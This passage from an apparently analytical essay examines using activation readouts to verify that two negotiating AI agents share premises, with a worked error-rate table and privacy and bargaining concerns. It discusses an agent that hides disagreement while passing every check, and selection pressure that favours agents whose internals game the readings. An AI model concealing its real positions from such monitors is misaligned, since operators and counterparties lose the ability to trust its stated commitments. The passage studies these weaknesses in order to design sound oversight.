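The reader has to show in advance that step 4 can detect a difference. The operator can tell one copy that the client has more money and check that the reading changes. Ni and Zou abandoned their first readout because it failed a similar test. For Qwen3.5-4B, they also required a premise to score at least 0.3 higher when a moderator asked the agent to assume it than when someone only mentioned it. This helps to distinguish a premise the agent is using from a passing remark. In preliminary data, the difference for Qwen3.6-27B was 0.28, which would have narrowly missed the threshold, and Ni and Zou recorded that they had replaced it with a looser test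 before collecting the final data. In a negotiation, the operator should fix the threshold before seeing either agent's result, because a side that lost out from a later change would have good reason to object.

Suppose B says publicly and privately that the limit is £40,000, but its activations favour the rival. Both agents learn of the mismatch from the report, and A asks B how it worked out the cost of the hotel. B explains that it left out catering because it expected a sponsor to pay for that. The agents had understood the limit differently. They change the premise to "the client will pay no more than £40,000, including catering", and each restates what this leaves for the room. Both have now openly committed to the same premise in the thread.

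B might instead insist that it meant the limit as written. The operator should then mark the premise as unsettled and let the debate continue without it, because the reading could be wrong. The operator should do the same if the reading favours neither the premise nor its rival, since a readout can miss something that an agent represents.

### How often would a "shared" verdict be wrong?

The answer depends on error rates that nobody has measured for a procedure like this, so the rates here are invented. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 premises over many debates, and the agents really share 800 of them. A premise gets the verdict "shared" only if it passes all three tests. Each test's pass rate is the share of premises that pass it, out of those that passed the earlier tests.

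| Test | Pass rate if shared | Pass rate if not shared | Shared premises left | Unshared premises left | Share of remaining verdicts that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Public answers | 95% | 60% | 760 | 120 | 13.6% |
| Private answers | 95% | 50% | 722 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Activations | 90% | 40% | 650 | 24 | 3.6% |

In general, if the agents share a proportion $s$ of the premises, and the whole procedure passes a proportion $a$ of the shared ones and $b$ of the others, then

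$$P(\text{not shared} \mid \text{verdict "shared"}) = \frac{(1-s)\,b}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

Here $s = 0.8$, $a = 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 \approx 0.81$ and $b = 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12$.

A debate usually rests on several premises, so even an error rate of 3.6 percent adds up. If ten premises all get the verdict "shared" and the errors are independent, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one verdict is wrong. The check is least reliable between agents that disagree a lot, because the error rate also depends on how many premises they share. If they share only half, 12.9 percent of the "shared" verdicts are wrong, even though the tests are just as good.

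The activation test helps only if it catches unshared premises that the private question missed. If both tests tend to miss the same ones, 90 percent of the remaining unshared premises might pass the activation test instead of 40 percent. Shared premises also pass 90 percent of the time, so the error rate would stay at 7.7 percent.

If B can pass every test while hiding a disagreement, $b$ becomes 1 and about 24 percent of the "shared" verdicts are wrong. The operator would do slightly better by assuming that every premise is shared, which would be wrong 20 percent of the time.

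The procedure also sends 326 of the 1,000 premises back for discussion, including 150 that the agents already share. These false alarms do little harm if a few messages settle each one, but they do serious harm if each one makes A doubt B's honesty.

### Privacy, bargaining and pressure

A reader with full access to B's activations could look for much more than the agreed premises, including B's instructions and its client's documents. Publishing only verdicts, or using a zero-knowledge proof for each reading, would limit what A learns. But A can also learn from a missing result. Song shows that if a provider sometimes fails to produce a proof for reasons that depend on hidden activations, an observer can eventually learn about those activations from the failures. Similarly, if B lets the operator check every premise except "the seller would accept £900", A can guess why. The parties should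 agree on the list of premises before anyone takes a reading, and leave their lowest and highest acceptable prices off it.

Suppose A represents a buyer who would pay £1,200, and B represents a seller who would accept £900. If neither agent can read the other's internal state, they might settle on £1,050. If only A learns the other side's limit, A can hold out for £900 and keep the whole £300 for the buyer. If each learns the other's limit, neither has that advantage, but they still have to decide how to divide the £300. Agents can have good reasons to keep their limits private, so refusing a check isn't evidence of bad faith. Delivery dates and technical requirements are better things to check, since both sides usually lose if they misunderstand those.

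A published mismatch can also pressure an agent to conform. If the report shows that B's activations conflict with A's position, B may drop a good objection to clear the warning. An operator makes this worse by rewarding agents for "shared" verdicts or replacing those that cause mismatches. Over time, the agents that remain may be the ones whose representations produce the desired readings, so the readings would show more agreement but be weaker evidence of it. The operator can reduce this pressure by keeping readings out of training and having both agents examine each mismatch. But A would still have to take the word of B's developer that it does the same.
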